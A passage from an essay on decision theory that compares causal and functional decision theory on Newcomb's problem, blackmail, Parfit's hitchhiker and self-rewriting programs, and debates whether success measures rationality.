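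Later work on agents with imperfect memory suggests why builders might judge by single acts anyway. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) treats finding a best policy as maximizing a polynomial, of which the driver's 4p − 3p² is a small example. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given target, even when policies that narrowly miss it don't count, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Optimization algorithms can more easily find a policy that no single deviation would improve. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that every such game, including those with several players, has at least one policy of this kind. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies such policies explicitly because the best ones are so hard to find. The best policy is among them, as the paper points out, but the algorithm may return one of the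 others.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

So far, the Predictor has been at least as good at calculating as the agent. Suppose now that the agent has much more computing power than the Predictor. The Predictor can't run the agent's program, so it forecasts the agent's choice by reasoning about the program in general terms. The agent can work out every step of that reasoning before it chooses.

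Being able to work out what the Predictor put in box B can cost the agent nearly a million dollars. Once it has done so, it is like someone looking into a transparent box, and it takes both boxes whatever it finds. The Predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent, so she leaves box B empty. A simple program that returns ONE without calculating anything would have received the million.

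A formal version uses agents that search for proofs, as FairBot does. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then $1,000, and it takes the first act for which it finds one. The result depends on which party has the stronger axioms and which has more time:

- Let the agent reason in set theory, which can prove that Peano Arithmetic (PA) makes no false claims, but only up to some length of proof. The Predictor reasons in PA without a limit. The agent can prove that it will one-box if and only if the Predictor proves that it will. It finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000, then finds one that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and takes one box. The Predictor has proved as much and filled it.
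- Now exchange their abilities. The agent reasons in PA without a limit, so it can trace the Predictor's whole calculation and prove what is in the box. But PA can't prove that the Predictor's stronger axioms are sound, so the agent has no proof that the forecast must match its act. It takes both boxes, and the Predictor, who can prove that it will, leaves box B empty.

The second agent loses because it knows the contents of the box but doesn't know that the forecast is reliable. One could argue that two-boxing is correct for an agent with that gap. However, the agent would find it hard to close the gap by its own reasoning, since a consistent system as strong as PA cannot prove even its own consistency, let alone the soundness of a stronger system.

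Choosing a whole policy doesn't automatically help. UDT, as usually stated, sets aside what the agent has observed, but this agent learned the contents of the box by calculation, and UDT uses the results of calculation when it compares policies. To get the million, the agent would have to think long enough to see that one-boxing is the better policy, choose that policy before working out the Predictor's answer, and then stick to it whatever it went on to prove. Demski acknowledges that simple formal models of theories like FDT fail on problems of this kind, and treats solving them as a requirement for a better account of logical counterfactuals.

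## Whether success measures rationality or only good program design

Two-boxers can accept one-boxers' calculations of which policies earn the most and still deny that one-boxing is rational. They say a ranking of policies is useful for deciding what kind of agent to build or become, whereas decision theory is about what an agent ought to do in the situation she is in. On this view, judging programs does not settle which choice is rational.

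### The charge

Chappell's 2010 post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a LessWrong user, AdamBell, who used to think Newcomb's problem showed that irrationality sometimes pays. AdamBell came to believe that this answered the wrong question, and that the right one was which decision theory leads to the greatest payoff, not which decision pays best at the time. Chappell also quotes Yudkowsky's advice to start with the agents who leave with a lot of money, work out what kind of agent tends to do so, and only then infer what is reasonable. Chappell objects that this conflates desirable dispositions with rational acts. If someone paid people whenever they honestly believed the conclusion of a fallacious argument, the richest people would be bad reasoners, and nobody would study them to learn how to reason.

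Schwarz put the distinction in terms of design in 2018. He accepts that one can ask which decision rule an engineer should choose to maximize an agent's lifetime utility, and that the engineer should consider how the agent's known dispositions affect which problems it meets. But he doesn't think her answer settles which choice is right once a problem has arrived. Bentham's Bulldog put it more bluntly in 2026, writing that decision theories are theories of rationality, "not of how to program an AI", and that people who care only about programming shouldn't claim to have a better decision theory than the philosophers.

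Taken literally, this last claim goes too far. Writing a program is an act, so a theory of rational action should cover the choice of which program to write. The claim is more plausible if it means that a judgment about the choice of program doesn't carry over to the program's output.

Greene thinks that success does measure rationality. He compares inventing a decision theory to engineering, and testing one to science, much as a pharmacist tests a medicine. A *success-first* decision theory is one that we accept because of the results its users get, not because it follows from appealing axioms. If we test theories this way, the rational act is the one that the most effective theory recommends.

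Greene takes the idea partly from Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. According to Greene, under standard game theory they would pick at random, which works half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is the rational one, whatever its rationale. His example is convincing, but everyone agrees about what counts as doing better in it, while people disagree about that in Newcomb's problem.

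### What counts as a fair test

If a demon killed everyone who uses causal decision theory, its users would get terrible results, but Greene doesn't count this against the theory. Similarly, a flu treatment may be effective even if treated patients do worse than those on a placebo because someone poisoned everyone who received it and no one else. He therefore admits only *theory-extensional* problems, in which the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the Predictor rewards agents it predicts will one-box, whatever theory leads them to do so.

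Yudkowsky had drawn a similar distinction in defining decision-determined problems. A problem doesn't qualify just because people who made the same decision have so far received the same payoff. He imagines two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who took A was ill for a week, and everyone who took B was ill for a month. But everyone who took B happened to have the same genotype, and B would have made people with the other genotype ill for only a day. If people with that other genotype know this, they would be foolish to choose A.

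The definition therefore concerns the mechanism that produces the payoffs. Each step of that mechanism may depend on nothing about the agent except how she decides in a decision she definitely faces, earlier or later in the problem. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism uses how she decides twice, first when the Predictor fills box B and again when the agent takes her boxes.

Yudkowsky also defines a narrower class of *action-determined* problems, in which the mechanism responds only to acts the agent has already performed. No agent can do better than a CDT agent on these. He admits that it sounds fair to hold people responsible only for what they have done. Newcomb's problem is not in this class, so a two-boxer can call it unfair. Schwarz explains that, for the two-boxer, it is unfair because the payoff depends partly on the contents of box B, which the agent cannot control.

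Bentham's Bulldog describes a predictor who puts a million dollars in a box for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and nothing for people who would one-box. Suppose the agent also faces Newcomb's problem, with the usual prizes, and all the predictions are perfect. She gets $1,000,000 in total if she one-boxes there, and $1,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,001,000 if she two-boxes. An FDT agent who knows about both offers will therefore two-box and do as well as anyone. If she never faces Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky's definition excludes the case, because the payoff depends on a decision she doesn't face.

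Read strictly, though, this part of the definition also excludes cases that one-boxers care about. One is Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky uses to show that such problems aren't all artificial. A man is stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver can read his face. Rescuing him would cost her $20, so she will take him home only if she expects him to keep his promise to pay her $100 once he is there. A man who wouldn't pay stays in the desert and never has to decide whether to pay. Similarly, when the boxes are transparent, someone who would take both on seeing the million finds box B empty.

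To include these cases, one-boxers need the wider definition of a fair problem, which lets payoffs depend on what the agent would do in situations she never reaches. That definition also makes Bentham's Bulldog's box a fair problem. Even for an agent who chooses whole policies, the best policy would then depend on how likely she is to meet this predictor compared with Newcomb's.

A reader of Schwarz's post devised a problem in which FDT in particular does badly, even though no one is punished for following it. In Schwarz's restatement, Alice gives Fred some money on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday, though she can't make him pay. She gives him $20 if she works out on Monday that FDT would recommend returning the $9, and $10 if it wouldn't, whichever theory Fred himself follows. Under FDT, returning the $9 is worth $20 − $9 = $11 and keeping it is worth $10, so an FDT agent returns it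 and ends up with $11. A CDT agent also receives $20 but keeps all of it.

The reader thought the problem fair by any normal definition because Alice treats all Freds alike. Its fairness seems to depend on how we imagine Fred deciding differently. If we change only his act, anyone who keeps the money has $20, whichever theory he follows. If we change FDT's output, an FDT agent who keeps the money has only $10, while a CDT agent who keeps it still has $20. The same decision then pays them differently, so the problem is not decision-determined. FDT and CDT disagree about which change to imagine, so a one-boxer can't call the problem unfair without relying on FDT's answer. The case supports Schwarz's complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many such problems,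 but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

### Average success and success in the situation

People who agree that a problem is fair may still measure success in it differently. Schwarz uses the example of a blackmailer who knows a secret that would ruin her victim. If the victim refuses to pay, the blackmailer reveals the secret, which hurts her too, so she threatens only people she expects to pay.

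Say that ruin costs the victim $100,000, that she demands $10,000, and that she predicts people correctly 99% of the time. She then threatens 99% of the people who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse:

| Policy | Average loss for everyone she considers | Loss for someone she threatens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 | $100,000 |

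An agent who follows FDT refuses, which is better by the first measure, while one who follows CDT pays, which is better by the second. Each theory therefore does best by the measure its defenders use. Similarly, in MacAskill's bomb case, followers of CDT and EDT who find a bomb survive, which Bentham's Bulldog counts as getting more utility.

In Schwarz's own example, the blackmailer demands only $1, and Schwarz thinks it insane to accept ruin rather than pay so little. One reader answered that an FDT agent would often pay too, depending on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. With the numbers above and a $1 demand, people who would pay lose 99 cents on average and people who would refuse lose $1,000, so FDT recommends paying. But Schwarz can restore the conflict by making the blackmailer more reliable, because refusing again has the smaller average loss once her error rate falls below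 about one in 100,000.

The same reader compared thought experiments to the small automatic tests that programmers run on software. Each test would take a strategy and return a score, and the right decision theory would get the top score on all of them. Schwarz replied that someone has to decide what counts as passing. In the blackmail case, a programmer could write a working test that runs the strategy on everyone the blackmailer considers, or an equally workable one that starts with the threat.

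"The situation the agent is in" is also ambiguous, because it could cover only what she knows or include facts hidden from her. In the original Newcomb's problem, people who know only that the boxes are in front of them do much better if they one-box, as EDT recommends. If we compare only people whose box B has the same contents, those who two-box do better by $1,000. With transparent boxes, the agent can see the contents, so both comparisons favour two-boxing.

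### Which experiment to run

Greene compares these choices to the design of an experiment. An experimenter who wants to find the effect of an act varies the act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the forecast. If she wants to find the effect of a decision theory instead, she varies the theory before the forecast is made and lets the forecast change with it.

Suppose an experimenter gives each participant, at random, a program that outputs ONE or a program that outputs BOTH. If she does so before a 99% accurate Predictor reads the programs, the one-boxing programs earn $990,000 on average and the two-boxing programs earn $11,000. If she instead installs them after the Predictor has read the participants' original programs and filled half the boxes, one-boxing earns $500,000 on average and two-boxing earns $501,000.

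The first experiment varies the contents of box B along with the act, so a two-boxer will rightly object that it can't isolate what the act does. A one-boxer will rightly object that the second is no longer Newcomb's problem, because it has made the Predictor inaccurate.

Assigning programs at random does answer one of Bentham's Bulldog's arguments against FDT. In the smoking lesion, followers of EDT are less likely to smoke and so tend to be healthier, which seems to make EDT the most successful theory on average. But if an experimenter assigned people their theories at random, the lesion would be equally common among smokers and non-smokers, and the smokers would simply enjoy smoking. Greene reaches the same verdict, because neither Susan's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. (Susan is the smoker in the version he uses.)

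Greene also argues for testing theories instead of acts. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, and it would be odd for rationality to be one more obstacle. He suggests that among people with the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, those who do best should be the most rational.

It is hard to remove differences in luck without taking sides. In a passage by the causal decision theorist James Joyce, which Yudkowsky quotes, the two-boxer Rachel says she wishes she had Irene's options, not that she had made Irene's choice. If Rachel's empty box is bad luck, removing the difference means giving them both a full one, and Rachel then leaves with $1,001,000 and Irene with $1,000,000. Greene would say that Irene's full box isn't luck, because her decision theory caused it. The theory did cause it, but Rachel can answer that Irene's act of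 taking only one box did not.

Gibbard and Harper used the transparent boxes to argue against judging choices by the riches they bring. If the millionaires' success shows that one-boxing is rational, they argued, it should also show that someone looking at a million dollars ought to leave the extra thousand behind. They found this absurd and concluded that the argument from riches was faulty. Yudkowsky replies that they are judging the decision by how foolish the reasoning seems instead of by the results for people who make it. Greene accepts the conclusion about transparent boxes and uses it against EDT. Its followers get rich when box B is opaque but stay poor when they can see into it, so he thinks their riches with the opaque box don't vindicate their theory.

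Schwarz prefers to test theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By this test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He concedes that he can't prove his test is the better one. He also points out that philosophers have defended standard decision theories without appealing to success. *Representation theorems* derive the rule of maximizing expected utility from more basic constraints on rational preference, and Schwarz would like to know which constraints a defender of FDT rejects. The two sides could then argue about those constraints too, although people who reject CDT's verdicts may well reject a constraint that leads to them.

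### Building for a world with imperfect predictors

The hitchhiker case makes the engineer's question practical, because people can read each other's faces, though imperfectly. Yudkowsky argues that even a tiny ability to do this makes CDT's calculations wrong. Suppose a driver is only one percentage point more likely to rescue a man who would pay than one who wouldn't. If the man values his rescue at $1,000,000, being someone who would pay is worth $10,000 to him on average and costs him at most $100.

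An engineer could respond without giving up CDT. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT but cares about other people and has some pride. If the agent would rather see the blackmailer exposed than pay her, CDT recommends refusing. Caring about others also helps when an agent faces her clone in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Schwarz's version, two silent prisoners serve one year each and two who confess serve five each, while one who confesses alone goes free and leaves the other with ten. If each prisoner counts both sentences equally, silence can only help, because it reduces the total from ten years to two when the other is silent and leaves it at ten when the other confesses.

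This agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. One reader objected that he was abandoning the distinction between goals and strategies, and therefore any standard for comparing decision theories. That is a problem if the aim is to find the correct theory, but an engineer may not mind. She tests whole agents, including their goals as well as their decision rules, so her results needn't favour FDT even if she measures success by the average.

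### The successor that CDT would write

Yudkowsky argues against CDT using CDT's own standard. A CDT agent who cares only about money and expects to face the Predictor would replace her decision rule beforehand if she could. Yudkowsky calls an agent *reflectively inconsistent* if she would prefer a different decision algorithm to her own. He makes an exception for someone who values following CDT for its own sake, since perhaps no amount of money would persuade her to change.

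Yudkowsky writes that he cannot say he has shown CDT to be "irrational", and for the moment he leaves readers to judge whether his results are relevant. An agent who expected to meet the being that pays people for choosing alphabetically would also want a new algorithm, and nobody thinks this shows that her present one is irrational.

The program that CDT recommends writing is also not FDT. The program that rewrote itself at 7 p.m., described earlier, installed roughly this rule for Newcomb's problem:

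```
successor(time_read, time_written):
    if time_read > time_written: return ONE
    else: return BOTH
```

These are the average payoffs if the Predictor is right 99% of the time, even when she makes her forecast early and has to foresee the rewrite:

| Program that makes the choice | Forecast after the rewrite | Forecast before the rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 |
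| CDT's successor | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 |

For an FDT agent, the date of the forecast doesn't matter as long as the forecast depends on what her decision function returns. But CDT's successor treats two equally accurate forecasts differently if one came a minute before the rewrite and the other a minute after.

Yudkowsky overlooks this difference when he imagines Reena, a causal agent who can make binding resolutions. She resolves to act like Gloria, an agent who always makes the decision with the best payoff in decision-determined problems. He concludes that Reena becomes exactly like Gloria, but that is true only for forecasts made after the resolution. If the forecast was made yesterday, Reena has no reason under CDT to include one-boxing in her resolution, since it would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

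The successor also has to give up CDT for some of its later decisions about rewriting itself. If it kept CDT for those, then once the Predictor had finished reading, the successor would calculate that replacing ONE with BOTH would gain it $1,000, and would make the change. The Predictor would have foreseen this and left box B empty. The author therefore needs a rule that prevents the successor from repealing it, at least until the boxes have been opened.

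Greene encounters the same dependence on dates when he looks for a success-first theory. One candidate is Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, on which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do, judging by her credences before she had any evidence. Greene asks whether, at that point, she should think the forecast is still to come. Let P be her credence that it is. With an almost perfect Predictor, binding herself to one-box gains about P × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so under causal reasoning it pays only if P is above 0.001. It is hard to say what P should be for someone with no evidence.

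Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the problem, since it doesn't refer to causation or time, but his own causal test can't fully avoid it. If the Predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can influence it. Greene says an experiment on such a case might measure the effect of whatever produced the agent, but not the rationality of the agent's decisions. His test therefore gives the agent no reason to one-box in that case, although an FDT agent would one-box if the forecast depended on its decision function.

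When CDT's successor faces a later Predictor and returns ONE, writing the program was rational under CDT but its output is not, as in the programmer's version of Newcomb's problem. These verdicts are consistent, so a one-boxer still needs a further premise to show that the output is rational because writing the program was.

The example also makes it harder to dismiss program design as a separate subject. Someone who follows CDT as a theory of rational acts and expects to meet predictors has to decide whether to change how she will make future decisions. By CDT's standard, the rational choice is to make sure that she will not always follow CDT.

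FDT can also give different verdicts on the author and the program. Schwarz imagines an environment in which CDT agents get excellent options and FDT agents get only bad ones. An FDT author who expected to send a program there would have good reason to write one that follows CDT. If that program later faced Newcomb's problem, it would take both boxes, which is the wrong choice by FDT's formula even though the author was right to write the program. She has no such reason to replace FDT when the payoffs depend only on what her program decides and she knows how, because FDT would already produce the output she would want to write into the program.
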